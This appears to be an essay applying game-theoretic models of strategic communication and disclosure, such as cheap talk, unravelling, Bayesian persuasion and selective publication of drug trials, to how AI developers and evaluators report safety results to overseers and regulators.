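An evaluator who always wants approval can still be believed about which of two options is better. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of keeping her money. If the seller says nothing, she buys half the time. If he tells her which good is better, she buys two thirds of the time. He has no reason to lie, since he earns the same from either sale.

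This works because the two goods look alike beforehand. Che and colleagues show how it fails when one option looks better, as with the evaluator who recommended the more familiar safeguards. In their numerical example, the value of the familiar project is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/3 to 4/3, and the value of the unfamiliar one anywhere from 0 to 1. As before, the evaluator places no value on the board's fallback of rejecting both.

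If the adviser always recommends the better project, the familiar project is worth 0.91 on average when he recommends it, and the unfamiliar one 0.78. If the fallback is worth less than 0.78, the board accepts either recommendation, so he can be truthful. If the fallback is worth more than 0.86, the board always takes it. Between those values, the board would accept a truthful recommendation of the familiar project but refuse one of the unfamiliar project, which gives him a reason to distort his advice.

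If the fallback is worth 0.82, the equations imply that the board accepts the unfamiliar project about 72% of the time when the evaluator recommends it. He therefore recommends it only when it is at least 1.38 times as good as the familiar one. This raises its average value when recommended to exactly 0.82, the same as the fallback, so the board is willing to accept it some of the time. But the evaluator recommends the familiar project in just over half of the cases where the unfamiliar one is better. The board knows this but can't correct for it, because it can't tell which cases they are.

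The board's expected payoff falls from 0.883 with truthful advice to 0.871. This loss is modest, but it comes from having a better fallback, which would normally help the board. Che and colleagues show that the board would do better to promise to accept whichever project the evaluator recommends. That promise is hard to defend for safety decisions, because the main reason for board review is the power to shelve a dangerous model. The board could instead have the evaluator compare safeguards before anyone discusses whether to shelve the model, although he will still slant his advice if he can foresee that discussion.

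### When lying has a cost

Cheap talk models assume that lying carries no direct penalty. In practice, an audit may expose the evaluator, he may have to spend time making the numbers fit, or he may dislike lying. Kartik adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The evaluator now reports a number *r* on the safety scale and, in addition to his other losses, incurs a penalty of *k*(*r* − θ)², where *k* sets how severe the penalty is.

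Take a bias of *b* = 0.3, which is too large for cheap talk to convey anything, and set *k* = 1. Kartik's solution divides the systems in two. Up to a true safety of about 0.60, each system gets its own report, and the relation between the two is

θ = *r* − (*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kr*/*b*)).

Every system above 0.60 gets the top report of 1. A lower system, such as one at 0.30, gets a report of about 0.55, but the overseer knows the formula and correctly infers 0.30.

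He inflates the report even though she discounts it, because if he honestly wrote 0.30, she would apply the same discount and conclude that the system was at 0.11. Each evaluator has to exaggerate because the others do, and each bears the burden of lying without gaining any credit for it. A company that switched to plain reporting while its rivals kept inflating would look worse than it was, unless it could first convince readers that it had changed.

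The remaining loss of information occurs because the scale has a maximum. Evaluators must give better systems higher reports to distinguish them from worse ones, and eventually no higher reports are left. The overseer can't tell a system at 0.65 from one at 0.95, so she acts as if both were at 0.80. The most favourable report is again the vaguest. Even so, the variance of her error falls from 0.083 to about 0.005. If *k* were 0.05 or less, all evaluators would report 1 and she would learn nothing.

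Lying costs therefore make the reports more informative, even though every report except those at the ends of the scale is false. An investigator who compared the reports with the truth would find nearly all of them exaggerated, and might wrongly conclude that the overseer had been deceived. As *k* grows, the reports approach the truth. Legal penalties for false statements are one way to raise *k*.

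### Readers who believe too much

All of this depends on the overseer knowing how much to discount. In the last example, a newcomer who took the reports literally would estimate the system's safety at 0.55, while her colleague would correctly infer 0.30 from the same reports.

Evaluators may write with credulous readers in mind. Kartik shows that if a fraction *q* of readers are credulous, the evaluator behaves as though he faced a lying cost with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*). If half the readers are credulous, *k* is 1. He limits his exaggeration because a credulous reader acts on whatever number he gives, and an extreme one would push her further than he wants. Sceptical readers, who understand what he is doing, can therefore learn from his report.

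An ordinary penalty for lying pulls the developer's report towards the truth, θ. Here nothing does, because he does best with credulous readers by reporting θ + *b*, which is what he would most like them to believe. If his bias is large enough that he always wants readers to think the system perfect, he always reports that it is perfect, and nothing restrains his exaggeration. Credulous readers are then as wrong as they can be, and sceptical readers learn nothing because the report never changes.

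A published safety document has both kinds of reader. A specialist who has read ten of them knows roughly what "low risk" has meant in the past, but a customer or journalist reading their first one may not. Whether the document misleads therefore depends on who is reading it.

### When the two sides meet again

An evaluator who will report again next month risks losing the overseer's trust by lying today. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), for example, each pair of subjects played a reporting game for twenty rounds, with a new fact to report in each. Suppose being believed is worth 1 to an evaluator in each round, and a lie earns him an extra 5 once. If the overseer always finds out after the round and never trusts him again, he stays honest as long as more than five rounds remain.

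Reputation deters lying much less if lies are hard to detect. If she discovers only one lie in four, then even in the first round, with nineteen rounds to come, he expects to lose only 4.75 by lying (19 × ¼), which is less than the 5 he gains. So he lies from the start. Reputation also works badly when the stakes vary. If a lie in one round would gain him 15, he will tell it unless more than fifteen rounds remain, and the trust he built up on minor matters makes the lie more effective.

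Concern for its reputation can keep a developer honest only if the overseer thinks the developer might be honest by nature. If the overseer were certain that the developer was an opportunist, she would ignore its report in the last round, when it has no future to protect. Knowing this, the developer would have no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. A long record of accurate reports is therefore most reassuring when someone has been able to check them and when the earlier reports mattered as much as the next one does. Both conditions are unlikely to hold for a rare and catastrophic hazard.

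### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test these models directly because, unlike a regulator, they know the truth and decide how far the two sides' interests diverge. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had subjects play Crawford and Sobel's game for money at different levels of bias. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information as the bias grew, and average earnings were close to the prediction. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory predicts even in its most informative equilibrium.

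Experiments have repeatedly found this *overcommunication*. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), Wang, Spezio and Camerer gave senders a reason to exaggerate and tracked their eyes while they chose a message. The messages were again more informative than equilibrium predicts. Together, the messages and the senders' eye movements predicted the true state about twice as often as equilibrium play would allow. Receivers could have earned 16 to 21% more if they had been able to use that information.

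The eye movements fitted what economists call *level-k* thinking, a simple account of how people reason. The most naive sender tells the truth, and the most naive receiver believes him. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed, so he exaggerates by the amount he wants the receiver to overestimate. A slightly more sophisticated receiver expects this exaggeration and subtracts it. Real people stop after a step or two, so much more of the truth survives in their messages than would in equilibrium, where the reasoning never stops.

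*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reviews 25 years of such experiments and finds good support for the prediction that more conflict means less information, but little or none for the predicted intervals. Minozzi and Woon suspected that experimenters had encouraged exaggeration by making subjects choose from a short list of numbers. But when they let senders write in their own words, both the exaggeration and the overcommunication persisted. This result is relevant to safety reports because they are mostly prose.

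Experience may reduce this openness. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders, each with private preferences, reported to one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, increasingly so over time, and communication broke down. This is a reason to be wary of relying on a second reporter whose motives are equally unclear, and of assuming that professionals who write these reports for years will be as open as inexperienced laboratory subjects.

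The closest case to approving or rejecting a system is a game in which the receiver decides whether to invest. In *Do Liars Believe?*, 60% of senders sent a favourable message when the facts were unfavourable, and 67% of receivers who got a favourable message invested. If evaluators lied at the same rate in the earlier example with 100 models, the overseer would receive about 86 "pass" reports, 19 of them for unsafe models. A trusting overseer would release all 86. An overseer who knew the rate of lying would be about 78% sure that each model was safe, which is below the 90% she requires, so she would release none. The 40% who are honest therefore make the reports informative but not reliable enough to act on, and they also make it more tempting to trust the evaluators who lie.

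People also consider how much a lie harms its victim. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, gave senders two options, one better for the sender and the other better for the receiver. The receiver chose between them knowing nothing about the payoffs except what the sender told her (Behnk and Reuben 2021, *On Lies and Hard Truths*). When a successful lie earned the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When it earned the sender $1 but cost the receiver $10, only 17% did. When it earned the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, 52% lied. Gneezy also let other subjects choose an option directly, without lying, and more of them took the selfish one at all three levels of stakes, so some people who would take the money won't lie to get it.

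These results give reasons to expect both honesty and lying in safety reports. The harm from a dangerous product can be enormous, which should discourage lying. But the harm is also uncertain and falls on strangers, while the reward for a favourable report is immediate and personal. In Gneezy's experiment, by contrast, senders knew exactly how much money their lie would cost and that one person would lose it.

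Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 experiments in which subjects reported something only they could see, such as the roll of a die, and earned more for some reports than for others. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If subjects are paid the number they report from a die roll, honest reports average 3.5 and the highest-paying report is 6, so this means an average report of about 4.1. The best explanation was that people want both to be honest and to appear honest to others. In these experiments, though, a lie usually hurts only the experimenter, and no boss or colleague wants a particular number.

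Fong and Wang (2023), in *Extreme (and Non-Extreme) Punishments in Sender-Receiver Games with Judicial Error*, let receivers pay to punish a sender after seeing an unreliable signal of the truth. Receivers punished less often when the punishment was harsher, apparently because they worried about hurting an innocent sender. The possibility of punishment improved the use of information overall, but mainly because receivers followed the senders' advice more. Senders didn't necessarily exaggerate less.

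## Withholding results and choosing which tests to run

A developer can leave a bad test result out of its report instead of lying about it. It can also avoid getting a bad result by picking an easier test, stopping while the numbers look good, or not testing at all. Models of *verifiable disclosure* cover evidence that its owner can withhold but can't falsify. Logs of tests that an outsider can rerun come close to this. Kartik treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two extremes: lying is impossible in verifiable disclosure and carries no penalty in cheap talk.

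### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose a developer has tested a system, and the overseer knows it has. Depending on the result, the chance that the system is safe is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the overseer considers all four equally likely. The developer can publish the result or withhold it, and it wants her to be as confident as possible that the system is safe.

If developers kept quiet whatever they found, she would estimate 50% after every silence. A developer at 60% or 80% can do better by publishing. Once those two publish, only the developers at 20% and 40% are still silent, so her estimate after silence drops to 30%, and the developer at 40% publishes as well.

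| Results that developers withhold | Her estimate after silence | Results they would rather publish |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 50% | 60% and 80% |
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | None |

Economists call this *unravelling*. The developer at 20% can keep quiet if it likes, but she will know why.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can't lie about it. If he leaves the box unlabelled, she concludes that it is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have written "at least three". A vague label doesn't help him either, because if he writes "at least six", she expects exactly six. Grossman makes the seller a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller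 has the most to gain from misleading her.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion without going step by step. Any developer can make the overseer believe the truth by publishing everything, so no developer will settle for a less favourable belief, and the overseer's beliefs are never too low. But a rational overseer's beliefs are right on average, so they can never be too high either, and she learns the truth about every system.

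Milgrom also considers an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the seller shows her. He dismisses it because she would have to disregard precise evidence relevant to her decision. In cheap talk, by contrast, ignoring the sender can be sensible.

Grossman's result bears on a question of law. If unravelling works, a ban on false statements is enough, and a duty to disclose adds nothing. That conclusion needs all of the following to hold:

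- The developer has a result, and the overseer knows that it has one.
- She can check whatever the developer publishes.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- She knows which way the developer wants to move her opinion.
- She works out what silence means.

Unravelling can also stop early without doing any harm. If the overseer approves only systems that are more than 50% likely to be safe, developers whose systems are at 20% and 40% have no reason to publish, because she will reject those systems either way. She knows less about the bad systems but makes the same decisions.

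The condition about the developer's wishes is easy to overlook. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a model by Wagenhofer in which good news pleases investors but may also provoke someone else into an action that hurts the company. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate values. An AI developer could be in a similar position if investors want a powerful model and regulators restrict the most powerful ones. In that case, an overseer who sees no result can't tell whether the developer is hiding a very strong result or a very weak one.

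### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In the explanation Smith works through, outsiders can't tell whether managers have the information, and managers who don't have it can't prove that they don't.

Let a system's safety again be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has a test result, which shows the safety exactly. A developer with a result hides it below some cutoff *T*. Silence then comes from two groups. Half of all developers have no result, and their systems have an average safety of ½. Another ½*T* have a result and hide it, and their systems have an average safety of *T*/2. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so

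*T* = (½ × ½ + ½*T* × *T*/2) / (½ + ½*T*).

This rearranges to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, which gives *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Developers publish every result above that threshold and withhold the rest.

If a result exists with probability *q* instead, the same steps give

*T* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that a result exists | Developers hide results below | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
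|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, developers can hide fewer results, and reporting nothing looks more suspicious. Even when 99% of developers have tested, those with results still hide the worst 9% of them.

When a developer reports nothing, a rational overseer's estimate of its system's safety is still correct on average. At *q* = 0.5 she estimates 0.414 for every such system, but those with hidden results average 0.21 and the untested ones average 0.5. She is therefore too generous to developers who hide results and too harsh on those who have none.

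A credulous overseer assumes that silence means nobody ran a test, so she keeps her estimate at 0.5. Developers then withhold any result below 0.5. Systems with no reported results actually average 0.42 if half of developers have results, and 0.30 if nine in ten do. Her error is therefore largest where testing is routine, which is also where she has the most reason to doubt that silence means no test was run.

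A developer can also hide bad results when a test sometimes fails to give an answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces high quality when he finds it and says nothing when he finds low quality, so buyers can't distinguish his bad findings from inconclusive ones. AI developers have many opportunities to do the same, since a run can crash or evaluators can disagree about how to score it. When a system card omits a test, readers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

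In Dye's model, a developer with a good reputation doesn't disclose more than others, at least when values are normally distributed. Smith shows that the probability of disclosure stays the same when the average or the spread of the values changes, as long as everyone knows about the change. Readers expect more of a better developer, so when it stays silent, they think it is hiding results that are bad by its own standards.

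Telling readers which tests took place does help. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Even without seeing the results, an overseer who had a list of every test the developer has started could treat each unreported result as bad news, which would give the developer a reason to report it.

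### When publishing is costly

A developer may have an innocent reason to withhold results. Details of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and details of how the developer trained the model could help a rival. Smith works through a model, due to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which disclosure lowers the developer's payoff by a fixed amount *c*, measured on the safety scale. Safety is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so if developers stay silent below a cutoff *T*, readers infer that a silent developer's safety averages *T*/2. A developer at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosure and silence, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. Developers therefore hide everything below 0.2 when *c* is 0.1, and hide everything when *c* is 0.5 or more.

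Here the overseer knows that a result exists, so she can infer more from silence than in Dye's model. If *c* = 0.1 and the developer stays silent, she knows the system is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. She would be much less sure if the developer might not have tested.

The developer would prefer never to publish anything. Disclosure leaves the overseer's average belief at 0.5, and at *c* = 0.1 it lowers the developer's average payoff by 0.08. The developer publishes good results only because the overseer would take silence as a sign of bad ones. Outsiders may still gain a great deal from the information, so the developer's preference is a poor guide to how much it should disclose.

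Companies use the cost of disclosure as an excuse for withholding information when they can, but sometimes the cost is real. Smith cites studies which find that firms frequently redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places and times when analysts ask. The studies attribute this to a wish to protect commercially sensitive information. Outsiders can't distinguish such a refusal from a refusal to admit bad news, but someone who can read the original without publishing it, such as an auditor, could.

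Some evidence is too hard to explain to the person who needs it. Grossman's example is a doctor who could describe his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient several years of medical training. He suggests a warranty for such cases. A buyer can't inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but she can see when it breaks down, and a manufacturer that knows its cars are good can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns. If it offers less than a full warranty, she infers that its cars are less reliable. An AI developer could likewise accept full liability for accidents. The argument weakens if an accident could cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay in full, so even a careless developer could afford to make the promise.

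These models also predict too much silence. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, more often than the models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they wait. The models assume that a manager cares only about today's share price, which is rarely true.

### Readers who miss the omission

Suppose some readers infer nothing from silence. In the example with four possible results, they stay at 50% after a silence, while the rest reason as before. If the developer cares about the average reader's belief, the developer at 20% gains by keeping quiet, however few inattentive readers there are. If more than half of readers are inattentive, the developer at 40% keeps quiet as well. At 60% inattentive, the average belief after silence is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%.

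Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. These are nearly ideal conditions for unravelling, since everyone knew that every sender had a number, and showing it cost nothing.

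Senders nevertheless showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who withheld more were acting on those beliefs. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what had been left out, so withholding benefited the senders, as they had expected.

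The finding about feedback is a problem for safety oversight because board members may get little of it. A receiver in the laboratory can learn within an hour what silence usually means, but a board member may see a few launches a year and may never learn what a missing test would have shown. Professional regulators have more practice and a stronger reason to ask, so they are probably less credulous than the students. It is harder to say the same of customers and journalists.

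### Reporting only the best of several tests

Readers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, a seller has *N* pieces of evidence but the buyer can take in only *k* of them. In equilibrium, he shows her the best *k*, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her.

For example, suppose an unsafe system passes any one test with probability 0.2, and a safe one passes with probability 0.9. The developer runs five tests with independent errors and reports one pass. The chance that an unsafe system passes at least one of them is

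1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

and a safe system is practically certain to. If the overseer starts at 70% and thinks that the developer ran a single test, she will raise her estimate to 91%. If she knows there were five and that the developer picked the best, she should stop at 78%.

The 78% is an average that includes both systems that passed all five tests, which are almost certainly safe, and systems that passed one and failed four, which have less than a 1% chance of being safe, because the developer sends the same report for both. An overseer with time for only one result would do better to choose it at random herself, because the developer couldn't then steer her towards a good one. A pass would again mean a 91% chance that the system is safe, and a fail would mean a 23% chance.

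She can make these corrections only if she knows how many tests the developer ran. A developer that runs twenty tests and reports one can look exactly like a developer that ran only one. Milgrom points out that his main result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and in practice hardly anyone can.

A team can report only its best result without intending to deceive anyone. When a system fails an evaluation, the team may rerun the test because they sincerely think the setup was faulty, but be less likely to question the setup when the system passes. This misleads readers as much as deliberate selection would.

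### Choosing a test that is easy to pass

A developer that has to publish all its test results can still choose which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) ask how much someone can gain from choosing the test when the reader is fully rational and knows exactly how the test works. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The numbers in that example can also be used for a developer reporting on safety.

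Of 100 systems, 30 are safe. The overseer approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, so without a test she approves none. With a perfect test she approves the 30 safe ones. The developer prefers a test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so the overseer approves all 60.

| Test | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Correct decisions |
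|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The developer hasn't said anything false, and the recipient isn't misled, because a system that passes does have a 50% chance of being safe. But the test doesn't improve her decisions, since she gets 70 out of 100 right, the same number as if she had rejected every system without reading the results.

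Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is typical. When the overseer rejects a system, she is certain it is unsafe, since the developer would never design a test that fails a safe one. When she approves a system, she is only just confident enough to do so, because if she were any more confident, the developer could have designed the test to pass a few more unsafe systems and still have won her approval.

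Real developers can't tune a test this finely. If the test passed half of the unsafe systems instead of 3/7, only 30 of the 65 passing systems would be safe, and she would reject them all. A cautious developer would therefore leave a margin by choosing a test that passes somewhat fewer unsafe systems. But a developer could also bias its testing in its own favor without doing any calculations, by using weak elicitation or an easy set of tasks, or by testing for a danger that it already expects the system not to have.

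*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, recounts an extreme case of irrelevant testing from the history of medicine. In 1937, an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company may have been careless rather than calculating, but either way its tests could not have detected the danger.

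#### A stricter standard buys a better test

The overseer can improve the test without designing it. Suppose she commits to approving only systems that are at least 90% likely to be safe. Nine safe systems must then pass for each unsafe one, so the developer can let through only about 3 of the 70 unsafe systems. It wins approval 33% of the time instead of 60%, and she makes about 97 correct decisions instead of 70. But she would have to keep to the standard. She would be tempted to approve a system that was 60% likely to be safe, and a developer that expected her to do so would go back to the easier test.

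A developer's incentive to test also depends on what the overseer does without a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain from persuasion if the receiver would already do what the sender wants. An overseer who starts out 70% confident that a system is safe, and approves anything above 50%, will approve it without a test, so the developer gains nothing by running one and could lose the approval. If she instead rejects every untested system, the developer has to produce evidence to get approval.

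*Certified Safe* proposes a rule of that kind, modelled on US aircraft certification. No developer could release a covered model without a regulator's approval, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The regulator would set the requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one, as part of a certification plan that the two draw up together. The developer would still have a say in the design, but a regulator who helps write the plan can refuse a test that lets 3/7 of unsafe systems through, which the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example can't do. The regulator needs enough expertise to recognise such a test, and *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its scheme.

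All of this assumes she can see how the test works. If she can't, the developer could promise the 3/7 test and secretly run one that everything passes. A rational overseer would expect that and approve nothing, so even a self-interested developer may gain by letting outsiders inspect its methods. The developer lacks this incentive if the overseer simply trusts it.

### Stopping while ahead

A developer can get much the same advantage by choosing when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that tries to persuade an evaluator to approve a product, paying for research as it goes.

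Suppose again that the overseer starts at 30% and approves at 50%. The developer runs many small tests and publishes every result, so her estimate moves up and down in small steps. The developer stops as soon as she reaches 50%. Otherwise it carries on until she is certain that the system is unsafe. Her estimate can't rise on average, so if *p* is the chance of reaching 50%,

*p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 0.3,

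and *p* is 0.6. This is the same 60% as with the specially designed test, although each small test here may be perfectly fair.

Research costs money, so a developer will usually give up before the case is hopeless. If it gives up when the approver's estimate that the system is safe falls to 10%, its chance of approval drops to 50%. Half of the approved systems are unsafe, as before, and of the 30 safe systems in every 100, five are now abandoned. Raising the standard for approval to 90% would cut approvals to 25 in 100, of which 22 or 23 would be safe. But the developer would then abandon seven or eight safe systems, and more if the extra research needed for approval made it give up sooner.

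Henry and Ottaviani compare ways of dividing authority between a company and an evaluator, and apply the analysis to drug approval. They find that when research is costly enough, society does best if the company decides for itself. They measure the benefit to society by adding the company's payoff to the evaluator's, so for a dangerous product the conclusion holds only if the evaluator's payoff includes the harm to everyone else.

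Early stopping doesn't mislead an overseer who sees all the data and updates correctly, but it raises the false positive rate of a conventional significance test. A researcher who tests once, at the usual 5% level, for an effect that doesn't exist will find one 5% of the time. If he tests at five evenly spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result, he will find one about 14% of the time. A reader who sees only "significant at the 5% level" therefore needs to know how many times the researcher tested.

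### Choosing not to know

An evaluator who doesn't want to report bad news may prefer not to find any. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) lets the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model choose how much to learn. The sender has to pay for his information, and the receiver can't see how much he bought. Pei shows that the sender then tells the receiver everything he knows.

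An evaluator never pays to learn something that he intends to hide. Suppose he could find out whether a system's safety is 0.2 or 0.4, but would write the same report in both cases. He could run a cheaper test that doesn't distinguish the two, and nobody would notice. An investigator who searched his files for suppressed results would therefore find none, even though the overseer would still be poorly informed.

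Pei assumes that the evaluator has no other use for the information. That is doubtful for AI developers, who need to know what their models can do to improve and sell them. They are more likely to avoid tests that are useful only for safety assessments. Pei's result also depends on the overseer not seeing how the evaluator investigates. If she can see this, the evaluator may run a thorough test to impress her and then withhold some of the findings.

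When information is expensive enough, "safe" is not always the vaguest message in the model. In some equilibria, an evaluator who leans towards approval gives his most precise reports about the safest systems. An overseer therefore can't assume that favourable reports are the least informative without knowing how much the information cost to obtain.

A duty to disclose can discourage testing. In Dye's example with *q* = 0.5, the overseer's belief is 0.414 when a developer stays silent. Suppose a developer has no result but could secretly run a test for free. It would publish a result above 0.414 and hide anything lower, which would raise the belief to 0.586 on average, so being allowed to hide bad results gives it a reason to test. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish whatever they find, and the overseer trusts that they comply and treats silence as "not tested". The developer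 can then expect an average belief of 0.5 whether or not it tests, so even the smallest cost would deter it from testing.

Hiding bad results is still undesirable, because the overseer wants the developer both to run tests and to publish the results. A rule that requires publishing doesn't ensure testing, but she can get the developer to test by requiring it or by treating an untested system as unsafe.

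### What drug companies published

Withheld results are unusually easy to see in drug trials. Companies must give their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a drug, but for a long time they could choose which ones to send to medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal publications for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had 74 trials, with 12,564 patients.

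| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The drugs' measured effect was about a third larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the doctor would have been right that they worked but would have overestimated how well.

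The missing trials fit the theory very well. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had results that the FDA did not consider positive, so a doctor who treated every missing trial as a failure would have been wrong only once. But she had no list of the trials and couldn't know what was missing, which is the problem Dye describes rather than a failure of reasoning. The 11 trials that appeared as successes are a different matter, because the journals published misleading accounts of them instead of leaving them out.

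Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had not submitted the disappointing trials or editors had rejected them. Either way, a doctor choosing a drug would see the same distorted published record. The comparison measures that distortion but doesn't show how much of it companies intended.

Registration was meant to give readers the missing list of trials. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law extended the duty to register and required the results of many trials to be posted on a public website. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists and, if the researchers named the main outcome in advance, whether they later switched to a more flattering one.

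There is some evidence that registering trials in advance helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers registered their trials and named that outcome beforehand, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole difference, because ordinary care for heart patients had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

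Many results still went unreported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked at more than 4,000 trials whose results were due under the US law. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Anyone could see which results were overdue, but that alone did not get them published. Unravelling requires readers to count a missing result against the company, and doctors rarely check a register before choosing a treatment.

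Registration also does not restrict which tests a company chooses. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or one too short to reveal a side effect that develops slowly, and then report every result on time. Registration does not make anyone run the trial that would settle the question, either. Getting that trial run requires someone other than the company to have a say in which trials take place, as the FDA does when it decides what evidence it will accept.

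## Evidence on bad news inside organisations

To measure how much subordinates distort their reports to superiors, a researcher has to know what the subordinates knew. Psychologists can solve this problem in the laboratory by supplying the news themselves. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser did this in 1970 and found a tendency to keep mum about undesirable messages, which they named the *MUM effect*.

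In Rosen and Tesser's experiment, subjects learned that another participant should phone home about either very good news or bad news. They were more willing to tell the participant which kind it was when the news was good. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude obvious rewards and punishments, as well as any working relationship between the two people. Subjects therefore had little to lose by passing on bad news.

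Later experiments found the same reluctance, but their results suggest different causes. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women took part in pairs, with one giving the other good or bad news. The messengers were reluctant to give bad news to both friends and strangers, and the results best fitted a worry about how they would look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, compared news given face to face, by text message and by email. The reluctance was the same in all three, and it seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from a worry about appearances. An anonymous reporting channel would help with that worry but not with the fear of upsetting the recipient.

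*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which the people passing on the news had no personal contact with the recipient. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

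None of the economic models predicts this, because the messengers in these experiments had no stake in what the recipient did next. The simplest way to add the effect to the models is to assume that agents slightly dislike giving bad news. In Levitt and Snyder's model, for example, the principal would then have to pay a little more for each warning. But the experiments mostly measure whether people hesitate to give, or leave out, news about the recipient personally. An evaluator with a report due can't just keep quiet, and the news is about a system rather than the reader.

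### Ambition, trust and silence

People who report bad news at work usually have something at stake. William Read (1962) studied 52 superior-subordinate pairs of managers in three American companies. He asked both managers in each pair how difficult the subordinate's problems were, and used their agreement as a measure of how accurately the subordinate communicated. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. The link was strongest among subordinates who distrusted their superiors or thought their superiors had great influence over their careers, but it also held among those who trusted their superiors.

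This fits models in which a reporter's career depends on the person who reads the report. But it is weak evidence, because two people can disagree about a problem without either having hidden anything. For example, ambitious managers may take on unusual work that their superiors understand less well.

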